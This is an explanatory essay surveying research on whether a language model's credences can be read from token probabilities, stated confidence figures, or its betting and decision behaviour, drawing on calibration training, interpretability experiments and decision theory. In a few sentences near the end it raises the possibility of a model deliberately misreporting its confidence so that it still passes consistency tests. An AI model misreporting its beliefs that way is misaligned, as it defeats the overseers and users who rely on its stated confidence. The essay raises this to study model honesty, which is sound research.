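If the speaker has seen the toss and always reports it faithfully, the probability of "heads" is correctly 0.6. But speakers leave out what seems obvious, and some are deceptive or mistaken. If the speakers in the training text reported every head but only half of the tails, 60% of tosses would produce a report of heads and 20% a report of tails. A perfect model of that text would give "heads" a probability of 0.60 / 0.80, or 0.75.

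Where the speaker has not seen the toss, the reply depends on how the speaker turns a belief into a guess. Wagner and Abend write this as

P(reply y | prompt) = Σ_f P(f | prompt) × P(f(b) = y)

where b is the speaker's belief and f is a way of turning it into words. If half of the speakers name the likelier side and half guess in proportion to the odds, the probability of "heads" is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80. For this figure to equal the chance of heads, the belief must be correct and the speakers must guess in proportion to it. The latter is irrational for anyone who wants to be right.

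The same coin and the same accurate belief can thus produce a probability of 0.60, 0.75, 0.80 or 1 for the word "heads". Asking the model to state the probability removes the dependence on how speakers guess. The belief may still be wrong about the coin, which matters for predicting tosses but less for decision theory, since a prior can be mistaken and still be the agent's prior.

### Tests with known chances

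In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) compared next-token probabilities with chances that are easy to work out. They gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat ten prompts, such as "Flip a coin" and "Pick a Shakespeare play", and told the models to respond only with the result. A second set of prompts added a cue such as "fair" or "uniformly at random". They took five answers to each prompt and averaged the probabilities of the tokens the model chose.

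Every answer was a possible outcome, but the probabilities were far from the true chances. The table shows some of these probabilities, first without the cue and then with it.

| Prompt | True chance | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 0.5 | 1.0, then 0.999 | 1.0, then 0.998 |
| Roll a die | 0.167 | 0.96, then 0.924 | 0.3, then 0.593 |
| Pick a card | 0.019 | 0.4, then 0.13 | 0.6, then 0.994 |
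| Pick a Shakespeare play | 0.026 | 0.66, then 0.2 | 0.979, then 0.4 |

GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat each gave "heads" for all ten coin flips and a four for all ten die rolls. The cue usually moved GPT-4.1 towards the true chances, but it moved DeepSeek-Chat further away in four of the ten scenarios. In follow-up conversations, both models described the correct odds in words. A model can therefore put nearly all its probability on "heads" and still state that the chance of heads is one half.

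The samples are small, and the conversations were examples rather than a systematic test. A die face with a probability of 0.3 should come up five times in a row only about once in 400 attempts, so DeepSeek-Chat's answers may not fully follow the probabilities it reports. Textbooks also repeat the odds of a fair coin so often that a model could recite them.

The reward for accuracy does not explain the results either. With a fair coin, a model is right half of the time whatever it guesses, so rewarding accuracy would not favor heads. Wagner and Abend instead point to a general bias towards heads and to mode collapse, which is the loss of variety in a model's output after post-training. The prompts also asked the models to perform a toss, so there was no real coin for them to have beliefs about. Hofweber and colleagues would ask "Is it the case that the coin will land heads?", which Toney-Wails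 and Wails did not test. Their results are stronger evidence against treating any convenient token probability as a credence than against the Minimal Assent Connection.

Survey research shows a similar contrast. Researchers who use models to predict how a population's opinions divide have found that next-token probabilities are concentrated on a few answers far more than real opinions are. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that, in an earlier comparison, having the model state the percentages worked better than using next-token probabilities or having the model write out a long series of sample answers.

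### Random draws and temperature

Keeling and Street object that a stated probability is a random draw, so even if the model has a credence, whether one reply reports it correctly is partly a matter of chance. The credence therefore cannot be defined as a single stated probability.

They also suggest a reply, which is to ask the model many times. If it states 95% more often than any other figure in 100 trials, and nearly all its other answers fall between 93% and 97%, one could plausibly infer a credence of about 95%. People's answers vary similarly, since someone fairly sure of something might say 90% one day and 95% the next.

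How much the replies vary depends on the questions. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) reports that when a Claude model repeatedly rated its confidence on the same question, the typical standard deviation was 0.021 on one test of academic knowledge and 0.127 on a harder science test. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) found replies largely consistent across runs at temperature 1, though its models were judging experts' confidence in statements about the climate, not their own confidence.

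If a model states different probabilities when asked the same question repeatedly, this view must specify which summary of the replies is the credence. If the model replies "99%" nine times out of ten and "10%" once, its most frequent reply is 0.99 and its average is about 0.90. The choice matters because an agent with a credence of 0.99 should accept some bets that an agent with a credence of 0.90 should refuse.

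Keeling and Street treat repeatedly asking a model for a number and repeatedly asking it for a yes-or-no answer as versions of one method. Wagner and Abend's argument is a reason to separate them. A model that tries to guess correctly as often as possible would say "heads" in all 100 trials, but its stated probabilities could still cluster around 60%.

Temperature also affects the two methods differently. When asked about rain, the imaginary model from the first section gives "yes" a probability of 0.56 and "no" 0.24. When asked for a probability, it states 40% six times in ten, 30% twice and 50% twice.

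| Temperature | Token readout | Chance of stating 40% | Average stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The average does not change here because the replies are symmetric around 40%. In the lopsided case of "99%" and "10%", doubling the temperature would lower the average from 0.90 to 0.77. The most frequent number is the same at every temperature, because dividing all the scores by the same amount does not change their order. The objection from temperature is therefore weaker against stated probabilities than against the token readout, and sampling at the training temperature, as Keeling and Street advise, removes most of what remains of it.

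They still object that removing the distortions gives no reason to think that a model's replies reflect its credences at all, and they know of no mechanism that would guarantee this.

### Is the number an imitation?

Pretraining teaches a model to continue human text, in which people often say how sure they are. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model has therefore learned how people express confidence, "not how often they are right when they do". Keeling and Street raise the same worry about using self-reports as evidence that models have credences. A person's report of a credence is ordinarily evidence that the person has it, but training could explain a model's report even if the model had no such credence.

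Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, looked for evidence of imitation in the training data. They tested 11 models, all with public training data, on five sets of questions. For each answer, they retrieved ten training examples that resembled the question and answer, and ten that resembled the request for a confidence rating and the number the model gave. They estimated how strongly each example had influenced that number by comparing how training on the example would change the model with how training on the model's reply would change it.

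For OLMo2-7B, examples about the subject won these comparisons 1.42 times as often as examples that merely contained talk of confidence. For the larger OLMo2-13B the ratio was 0.78, so the generic examples had more influence. In general, larger models did no better than smaller ones. The method compares only 20 examples per answer, and Xia and colleagues acknowledge that estimates for single examples are noisy. Still, the OLMo2-13B result is what one would expect if the objection is right.

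Stated confidence can fail more plainly in small models. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) found that Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about images, stated a confidence of 0.90 in almost every case, even when the researchers degraded the images. The paper concludes that token probabilities are the better guide, because a model cannot produce them by imitation as it can a stated confidence. But pretraining also fits token probabilities to human text, and the near-certain opening tokens of Gemma4-31B showed that they can reflect habit.

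The best evidence against pure imitation comes from research on a model's internal workings. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 3 27B, a model made by their employer, Google DeepMind. They gave the model a question and the model's own short answer, and had it rate its confidence by choosing a category. They wanted to know whether the model works out the rating only when it has to state one, or evaluates the answer earlier and then retrieves the result.

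One study found traces of an earlier evaluation at the line break that follows the answer. Copying the network's internal activity at that point from a question with a low rating into one with a high rating lowered the stated confidence, even though the question and answer stayed the same. The reverse swap raised it, and swaps between questions with similar ratings had no such effect. The activity at the line break also accounted for much of the variation in stated confidence that the answer's token probabilities could not explain.

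So Gemma's rating is more than a stock phrase or a translation of its token probabilities into words. This partly supplies the mechanism that Keeling and Street found missing. Restoring the activity at the line break after disrupting the answer only partly restored the rating, so other processes probably contribute. The experiments also tested only a model's ratings of its own answers. They don't show whether it evaluates any proposition someone puts to it, as a prior over propositions would require.

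### Round figures

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model used between 15 and 28 of the 101 available numbers, and its three most common ratings made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of the total. Ratings still clustered on round numbers when the researchers used irregular scales.

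People also round the probabilities they state. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) notes that speakers treat multiples of five as round numbers and that listeners take "a 65% chance of rain" as approximate. Rounding to the nearest five makes little difference to most decisions. For example, an agent deciding whether to take an umbrella needs to know only whether its credence in rain is above or below 0.5.

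But rounding explains only part of the pattern. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 in 68.4% of its replies and was right in only 79% of those cases, and 79 rounds to 80, not 100. If a stated 100% were literally a credence of 1, the model should accept a bet at any odds, and conditionalization could never lower that credence. So anyone who takes stated probabilities as a prior has to read "100%" as "very confident" and then decide what number that stands for.

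Changing the response format recovers some of the lost information. Dai and Wang found that every model's ratings separated its right answers from its wrong ones better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on a scale from 0 to 100. Their measure, a ratio that equals 1 when the ratings use all the information behind the answers, rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.74 to 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) found that asking for a probability for each candidate answer gave better confidence scores than asking for a single number. This format is close to what Wagner and Abend propose, but it doesn't ensure that a model's probabilities for different questions are consistent with one another.

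These gains also raise a difficulty for the view. If changing the scale changes how informative a model's stated number is, then the number depends on the request as well as on the model, much as next-token probabilities depend on the wording of the question.

### Training a model to state the right number

Wagner and Abend grant that current models often state poorly calibrated probabilities. They attribute this to limits in the models' knowledge and reasoning, which ordinary post-training can improve. They think that removing a bias towards heads from the token probabilities, however, would require changing the training data or the loss.

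*ConfTuner* shows what such training can look like. Earlier methods needed a target number for each answer, such as the model's average accuracy on similar questions, because nobody knows the true probability that a given answer is right. The new method needs only to know whether the answer was right. It takes the model's distribution over the number tokens from 0 to N and computes a loss, the tokenized Brier score:

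ℓ(q, y) = Σ_i q_i (y − i/N)²

where q_i is the probability of the token for the number i, and y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Suppose N is 100 and the model puts 0.9 on "90" and 0.1 on "10". If the answer is wrong, the loss is 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.73. If it is right, the loss is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09.

The coin calculation explains why this works. If the answer has a probability η of being right, the number i has an expected squared error of (i/N − η)² + η(1 − η). The expected loss is the average of these errors, weighted by the probabilities q_i. This average is smallest when all the weight is on the smallest error, so the model minimizes its expected loss by giving a probability of 1 to the number i for which i/N is closest to η. For an answer that is right two times in three, that number is 67.

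Ideally, the model would assign a probability of 1 to a token that means 67%. It would then be certain about what to write but uncertain about whether its answer is right, which illustrates Wagner and Abend's distinction. This would also remove the objections from random draws and temperature, since a model that puts all its probability on one number states that number at every temperature.

In practice, the training only partly achieved its aim. It used 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires several steps of reasoning, and took about four minutes. The table gives the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, with answers grouped into ten bands by confidence. The last two columns average the results on HotpotQA and four other tests.

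| Model | HotpotQA before | HotpotQA after | Five tests before | Five tests after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.29 |

Qwen still had a large gap on the test it trained on, so a loss with the right minimum does not ensure that training reaches it. A small gap also doesn't show that a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Llama-3.1-8B answered about a third of the HotpotQA questions correctly, so it could have closed the gap by stating 33% every time. A better measure is how often the model rates a right answer above a wrong one, which would be 0.50 by chance. Llama's average on this measure rose from 0.59 to 0.67, a real but modest gain.

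The model's ratings were also worse when it had to give them before its answer, which fits the evidence from Gemma that the evaluation forms as the model completes its answer. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) examines a similar kind of training and found that it shifted a model's stated confidence by different amounts on different examples. The paper concludes that the model learns to read a confidence level off its own reasoning and does not merely learn a format, but it does not call the number a calibrated probability.

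A ConfTuner result counts against equating good stated probabilities with credences. The researchers trained the small Llama model to rate GPT-4o's answers, and its ratings had an average gap of 0.10, against 0.16 for GPT-4o's ratings of its own answers. Llama's number is a better forecast of whether GPT-4o is right, but it cannot be GPT-4o's credence. Keeling and Street distinguish more generally between eliciting well-calibrated probabilities from a model and measuring its confidence. They add that researchers who want honest models need to measure confidence, because a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person.

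A credence should also guide what the model does. *ConfTuner* reports that trained models improved more when they had a chance to correct themselves, but the researchers set the rule for when to revise, using a prompt that told the models to change any answer with a confidence below 50%.

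## The view that the prior is whatever explains the model's choices

If a model's credences should guide its actions, a researcher can infer its credences from its actions. A next-token probability or a stated probability is then correct only if it matches the probabilities that, combined with some utilities, explain the model's choices.

### From bets to credences

The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 measuring a person's beliefs by the gambles they would accept. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) lists Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Savage among the writers who concluded, through different arguments, that rational degrees of belief obey the probability axioms.

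Ramsey knew that simple betting odds are not a reliable measure of credence, because a second pound may be worth less to someone than the first. His method therefore starts with an event that the person doesn't care about, such as how a coin lands. If someone prefers tea to water but is indifferent between "tea if heads, water if tails" and the reverse, their credence in heads must be one half. We can then use that even chance to measure utilities. If tea has a utility of 1 and water 0, anything they value as much as the coin gamble has a utility of 0.5. Once this utility scale is fine enough, we can use it to measure other credences. If the person is indifferent between a sure outcome with a utility of 0.7 and "tea if it rains, water if not", their credence in rain is 0.7.

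Savage turned this idea into a general theorem in 1954. It concerns acts, which assign an outcome to every possible state of the world. Leaving the umbrella at home, for example, assigns "wet" to rain and "dry with free hands" to a dry day. The agent has preferences between acts, and Savage showed that these determine its credences if they meet certain conditions:

- The agent can rank any two acts, and if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
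- If two acts have the same outcome whenever it rains, the choice between them depends only on what they do on dry days. Savage called this the sure-thing principle.
- The agent's ranking of outcomes does not depend on the state, so it doesn't prefer tea to water only when it rains.
- If it would rather bet on rain than on a dry day for a small prize, it would also do so for a large one.
- No outcome is so good or so bad that an arbitrarily small chance of it outweighs everything else.

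An agent that meets these conditions chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility, with exactly one credence function. Its utilities are fixed except for the choice of zero and unit, like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

The theorem doesn't determine which credences the agent ought to have. An agent can meet every condition and still be as wrong as the desert forecaster in the first section. The credences are also unique only on the assumption that a given prize is worth the same in every state. For example, an agent might have a credence of 1/3 in rain but value money twice as much on wet days. It will make the same bets for money as an agent with a credence of 1/2 that values money equally in all weather, because 1/3 × 2 equals 2/3 × 1.

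### Inner states or summaries of choice

Many economists treat a credence as only a summary of such preferences. Keeling and Street call this the behaviourist reading, as opposed to the mentalist reading that credences are real inner states. They argue that researchers who attribute credences to language models are usually mentalists in practice. These researchers cite stated probabilities and repeated answers as evidence, whereas a behaviourist would look for consistent choices. The researchers also hope to learn how the model works inside, which a summary of its choices couldn't show.

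The two readings differ when a model's choices conflict with the probabilities it states. If a model says rain is 90% likely but reliably bets as if it were 75% likely, a mentalist can hold that it believes the 90% figure and bets badly. For a behaviourist, the bets define the belief, so the model's credence is 0.75. But if having that credence only means betting in a certain way, it cannot explain why the model bets that way, although it can still predict other bets.

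According to interpretationism, a related position in philosophy, a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, test whether language models' actions can be predicted this way, but they don't settle whether interpretationism is the right account of belief. Mentalists can use the same evidence, since choices are evidence of an inner state even if they don't define it. Anyone who infers credences from choices also has to account for utilities.

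### What a ticket price reveals

Suppose a model states a probability of 0.9 for some claim, while its next-token probabilities give the claim 0.6. It can buy a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. It buys at any price up to 0.75 and refuses above that.

If the model's utility is linear in money, each extra unit of money is worth the same to it. With a credence of p, buying at price c has an expected gain of

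p(1 − c) − (1 − p)c = p − c

which is positive whenever the price is below p. The model stops buying at 0.75, so its credence is 0.75. Neither of its two numbers is its prior for this claim.

The inference fails if utility is not linear. Suppose the model owns exactly 0.75, so that buying at the highest price takes everything it has. It will end with 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. We can set the utilities of these outcomes to 1 and 0, and write v for the utility of keeping the 0.75. The model is indifferent at this price, so

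p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = v

and its credence is v, which the price alone does not tell us.

| Utility of keeping 0.75 | Attitude to risk | Credence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Risk-seeking | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | Neutral | 0.75 |
| 0.87 (square root of the money) | Risk-averse | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | More risk-averse | 0.90 |

The same behaviour is therefore consistent with a credence equal to the token readout, the stated probability, or neither. But a risk-averse agent accepts only bets with a favourable expected return, so if the model is risk-averse, its credence is at least 0.75 and the token readout is too low.

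A better experiment offers the model a choice between the ticket and a lottery that pays the same prize of 1 with a known chance q. Both have the same two outcomes, so the model should prefer whichever gives the better chance of the prize, however it values the sums in between. If it switches from the ticket to the lottery when q passes 0.9, its credence in the claim is 0.9. This works only if its credence in winning the lottery matches the stated chance.

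This problem also arises in medical decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* that the same decision can fit different probabilities, depending on how heavily the model weighs each kind of error. If missing an illness is r times as bad as a false alarm, a model should diagnose illness when its credence exceeds 1/(1 + r). A model that starts diagnosing illness at a credence of 0.20 must weigh a missed illness four times as heavily as a false alarm. If its credence in those cases is really 1/3, it weighs a missed illness only twice as heavily.

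Yamin and colleagues deal with this by using the stated probability as a proxy for belief and then estimating the costs. They report that other ways of asking for the probability made little difference, and that all the models they tested struggled to describe the costs that best explained their decisions. The method is useful for studying a model's goals, but it cannot show that the stated probability is the prior, because it assumes this.

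### Models that bet against their own numbers

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) compared models' confidence with their actions in three experiments. They tested seven post-trained models, three with open weights (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small) and four with closed weights (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash).

They measured confidence in up to three ways: a stated probability, a token readout that used "T" and "F" instead of "yes" and "no", and sampled confidence. For sampled confidence, they counted how many of 100 answers drawn at temperature 1 agreed with the model's answer at temperature 0.

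| Experiment | Stated probability | Token readout | Sampled confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bets | Yes | Yes | No |
| Search tool | Yes | Yes | No |
| User challenge | No | Yes | Open-weight models only |

In the betting experiment, each model had $100, saw a market price for an event, and was instructed to maximize either linear or logarithmic utility. An agent with linear utility should bet everything on the side it considers underpriced. An agent with logarithmic utility should follow the Kelly criterion. If it thinks "yes" has probability p and the market price implies a lower probability m, it should bet a fraction (p − m) / (1 − m) of its money on "yes".

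As a warm-up, the researchers offered bets on a fair coin with heads priced at 0.25 or 0.75. GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet the right amount every time, and every model except Gemma always chose the right side. One worked example in the prompt for logarithmic utility wrongly recommended a stake of $13.30 on "no", where the formula gives $40. The error might have affected the size of some bets, but the example did give the right side.

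The main test used 366 questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, that opened after the models' training data ended. One question was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. Pal and colleagues asked for the models' confidence and their bets separately, then checked whether each bet was on the side that the confidence favoured. No model bet on that side more than 79% of the time under any combination of utility and confidence measure. The GPT models bet against their own confidence more than half the time in some conditions. With logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the best stake than a stake of zero would have been.

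Risk aversion can't easily explain these results, because it should make an agent bet less, not take a side with an unfavourable expected return. Learning from the market price is not an obvious explanation either, because a model that moves its estimate part of the way towards the price stays on the same side of it. But the betting prompt also told the model to form its own estimate, which may have differed from the one it gave earlier. When the two estimates are close to the market price, even a small difference between them can reverse the bet.

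The direction of each model's bets under linear utility had a correlation of about 90% with their direction under logarithmic utility. Pal and colleagues take this to mean that the models were consistent with themselves but not with their measured confidence. On that reading, a behaviourist could look for a prior in the bets alone. But a habit of favouring "no", or of backing the market favourite, would produce the same correlation without any belief about the events.

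In the second experiment, the models answered 400 trivia questions. In a separate conversation, they could answer again or use a search tool that the prompt described as reliably correct. The prompt told them to search only if they were unsure. Since "unsure" has no exact meaning, the researchers didn't set a threshold. They sorted the questions into ten groups by confidence and tested whether models searched less often as confidence rose. Their score is a rank correlation, where 1 means that searching fell with every step up in confidence, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means that searching rose with every step. Most scores were positive but well short of 1. Mistral's stated probabilities and Llama's token readouts were almost unrelated to how often the models searched.

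In the third experiment, the model answered a question and a simulated user then told it the answer was wrong. A consistent model should stand by its confident answers more often than its doubtful ones. The table gives the rank correlation between confidence and standing by the answer, averaged over tests of programming, factual knowledge, graduate-level science and school mathematics.

| Model | Token readout | Sampled confidence |
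|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.039 | 0.585 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.761 | 0.573 |
| Mistral Small | 0.421 | 0.684 |
| GPT-4o | 0.836 | Not tested |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.879 | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.436 | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.563 | Not tested |

Some individual results strongly reverse the average pattern. On factual questions, Llama's score with the token readout was −0.891, so it usually gave up answers with higher readouts more readily than those with lower ones. Asking the open-weight models to add a confidence percentage to their first answer raised the score for sampled confidence by 0.192 on average, but the score for the token readout by only 0.009.

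Averaged over the experiments, the score was 0.472 for the token readout, 0.361 for stated probabilities and 0.614 for sampled confidence. The researchers tested sampled confidence in only one experiment and on only three models, so its higher score doesn't show that it is the best guide to action. Better calibration was only weakly associated with consistency, with an average correlation of 0.17.

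Pal and colleagues consider two explanations. The measurements may have missed the confidence that guides the model's actions, or there may be no stable confidence to measure. They think both are probably part of the answer.

### Experiments with a closer fit

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found a much closer match. They offered models contracts to write short programs, with a $1 reward for success and a $1 penalty for failure. For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and decided whether to accept. The researchers ran 512 sequences of nine contracts, choosing the tasks so that the model could solve about half of them.

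Every model was overconfident, but its decisions were approximately rational given its stated probabilities. The models also appeared to be risk-averse. An agent with linear utility should accept any contract with a chance of success above 0.5. An agent that requires 0.7 weighs a loss of $1 about 2.3 times (0.7 / 0.3) as heavily as a gain of $1.

This conclusion assumes that the stated probability is the credence. A model that was not risk-averse would decline the same contracts if its credences were lower than its stated probabilities. The models also gave the estimate and the decision in the same conversation, so the estimate could have influenced the decision. Pal and colleagues asked for them separately, which is a stricter test of whether a model has one belief behind both.

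In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) test whether an approximately rational agent could hold a model's stated probabilities as its credences and act as the model does. The test doesn't assume any particular utilities. Their definition of approximate rationality allows some randomness in choices and covers agents that avoid unknown risks.

One requirement is that the stated probability should include all the relevant information the model uses to decide. Suppose a model states a 30% probability of illness for every patient in two groups, but diagnoses only the first group as ill. If illness turns out to be more common in the first group, the diagnosis carried information that the stated probability left out. The other requirement is that, as the stated probability of illness rises, the model should shift towards actions that are better when the patient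 is ill.

The researchers tested GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four kinds of medical diagnosis. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first requirement. Adding the model's action to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by 15% on average for Llama, and by 5% to 6% for the others. Only one of the 16 combinations clearly violated the second requirement.

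Yamin and colleagues conclude that stated probabilities are imperfect summaries of the models' knowledge, though the gaps are small for the strongest models. Rounding may account for some of the failures. A model that writes "30%" for credences of both 0.28 and 0.33 could still choose differently in the two cases. Passing both tests would not prove that a model holds the credence it states, because an agent capable of deliberate misreporting could also pass.

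Smolin and Wilder used a more demanding method. They asked nine models about 500 cases in each of three fields: screening for kidney disease, finding the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they collected three probability judgements and 13 decisions. They then estimated a single hidden degree of belief between 0 and 1 for each case and tested how well it predicted answers they had held back.

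For the most capable models, a single stated probability was enough to predict the other answers well. The predictions ranked two cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, against 50% by chance. In the best models, using that one probability gave over 90% of the improvement over chance that came from using all the other answers.

The experiment could also show whether the stated probability was on the right scale. The researchers gave the models equivalent instructions in three forms. In one version of the task, they told a model to act if the probability was above 1/3, told it that a missed case costs twice as much as a false alarm, or offered it a bet that wins two points if the event occurs and loses one if it does not. An agent with linear utility should act at the same credence in all three.

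Gemma 3 4B and other weaker models switched at different points depending on the wording, and often switched only at a higher probability when the choice was a bet, which risk aversion could explain. The strongest model in the comparison, GPT-5.6 Terra, came closest to the instructed thresholds, and the effects of wording largely disappeared. The design tied the hidden belief to the scale of the stated probability, so some agreement between the two was guaranteed. But if the model had been acting on credences well below its stated numbers, it should have switched at higher stated numbers than the instructions required.

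This is the best evidence so far that, in some strong models, the stated probability is close to the number that explains their choices. Smolin and Wilder did not measure the token readout, so their results don't show how it compares with the stated probability. The results also don't rule out the gaps that Pal and colleagues found with older models, which had to bet on one side or the other of a market price.

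A further experiment showed that a model's stated probability can depend on the particular run as well as on the model. Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reasoned about each case several times, and several stated probabilities were sampled after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities for a case came from differences in the reasoning. Probabilities from the same run as a decision generally predicted it better than probabilities from another run. A prior inferred from many separate conversations may therefore be an average of several priors.

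### Two numbers and a common cause

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested how token probabilities and stated confidence each related to a model's choice to answer or abstain. They gave 1,000 factual questions with four options to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek and Qwen. They first took the token probability of the chosen option, adjusted to improve calibration, and asked the model in a separate pass to rate its confidence on a ten-step scale. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

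Token probability and stated confidence both helped predict when a model would abstain. Stated confidence added information beyond token probability in all four models, even though it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. This counts against identifying the prior with either number alone. The researchers also found evidence of a richer signal in the network's activity just before the answer, which both numbers capture only in part.

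They also changed the signal directly in Gemma. They took the average difference in internal activity between high- and low-confidence questions and added it to the network's activity on new questions. Gemma abstained less often when they raised the signal and more often when they lowered it. This supports the mentalist, because an inner state seems to partly cause Gemma's choices. But the researchers ranked the questions by the gap between the probabilities of the best answer and of abstaining, so the difference they added may partly encode a tendency to abstain, and not only confidence in the answer.

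### What consistent choices guarantee

Savage's theorem requires preferences between all conceivable acts, but an experiment can only collect a finite number. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes using theorems that economists have proved for finite sets of choices. These theorems provide a test that the choices pass if and only if some prior and utility function could have produced them. Once the choices pass, they can show nothing more about this kind of rationality. The test doesn't require knowing what actually happened in the world.

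To test credences and utilities together, Andrews would give the model a budget to divide between claims that pay in different states, such as one that pays 1 if it rains and one that pays 1 if it stays dry, and repeat this at different prices. Federico Echenique and Kota Saito proved in 2015 which patterns of purchases could come from an agent with a single prior that gives every state positive credence and a utility function that is never risk-seeking.

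Suppose rain claims and dry claims each cost 0.50, and the model spends 100 on 120 rain claims and 80 dry claims. An agent that doesn't seek risk would make this choice only if it thought rain at least as likely as a dry day. In the next round, a rain claim costs 0.40 and a dry claim costs 0.60, and the model buys 70 rain claims and 120 dry claims. Such an agent would buy more of the claim that costs 1.5 times as much only if it thought a dry day at least 1.5 times as likely as rain, so no single prior fits both rounds.

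Andrews also proposes a measure of how serious the failure is. It counts one payoff as larger than another only if it is still larger after being multiplied by a factor e between 0 and 1. The score E is the highest e at which no contradiction remains. In this example the contradiction depends on 120 exceeding 80, so E is 80/120, or 0.67, and the penalty 1 − E is 0.33.

Even consistent choices may fit more than one prior. If the second-round prices had been 0.70 for rain and 0.30 for a dry day, and the model had bought more dry claims than rain claims, the two rounds would imply a credence in rain between 0.50 and 0.70. More rounds could narrow the range. Unlike an inference from the ticket price, this one doesn't require knowing the exact shape of the model's utility function, as long as the model is not risk-seeking.

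Andrews says a model could pass every test and still have terrible beliefs and goals. Andrews proposes penalising inconsistency in training, alongside other ways of teaching models what to believe and value. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) uses a related measure for stated probabilities to test forecasts of stock returns, but cautions that coherent responses may not reflect "true" beliefs.

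As of August 2026, Andrews knew of no such joint test of language models' choices. Earlier researchers had tested whether GPT-3.5's spending decisions were consistent with some utility function, and found them more consistent than people's in comparable experiments. Those tests involved only two goods and few budgets, and didn't examine whether one set of credences explained the choices.

### When choices break the rules

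A critic can accept the theorem and still object to the view, because an agent whose preferences violate Savage's conditions may have no prior. The economist Daniel Ellsberg gave an example of such preferences in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

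The first choice requires a credence in black below 1/3. The second requires a credence in black above 1/3, since both options include yellow. No prior satisfies both, and together the choices violate the sure-thing principle. Andrews cites research in which language models also showed this preference for known risks.

One response is to replace the single prior with a set of priors. In the theory Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out in 1989, the agent judges each act by its lowest expected utility under any prior in the set. Suppose the priors assign black probabilities from 0.25 to 0.42. A bet on red is then worth 0.33 and a bet on black 0.25, while a bet on "black or yellow" is worth 0.67 and a bet on "red or yellow" 0.58. The agent therefore makes both of Ellsberg's choices without contradiction.

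On this theory, a model with linear utility whose credences in the claim range from 0.75 to 0.90 would buy the ticket in the example for up to 0.75, but would not sell the same bet for less than 0.90. Its buying price would give only the bottom of the range, and the stated 0.9 could be the top. An experimenter who asked only for the buying price would wrongly conclude that the stated probability was mistaken.

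Another response is to measure how far the choices are from the rules. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) does this for people's choices, scoring how closely they fit theories with one prior and with several. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, proposes a graded measure for language models and applies it to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two tasks, sorting insurance claims and choosing between urns like Ellsberg's. Changing the sampling temperature had a detectable, structured effect on the measure in two of the four combinations of model and task. This suggests some departures from the rules come from the random sampling of tokens.

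If a model's choices only nearly fit a prior, the behaviourist can give it an approximate prior at best, since several priors may fit equally well. How much this matters depends on the decision. If all of them put the credence in rain between 0.60 and 0.70, an agent with the umbrella utilities used earlier should take the umbrella. If they range from 0.40 to 0.70, the agent's choices don't determine whether it should.

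The objection is weaker against mentalists, who can reply, as Hofweber and colleagues do about incoherent answers, that an irrational agent still has credences. But they then have to find the inner state without relying on the irrational choices.

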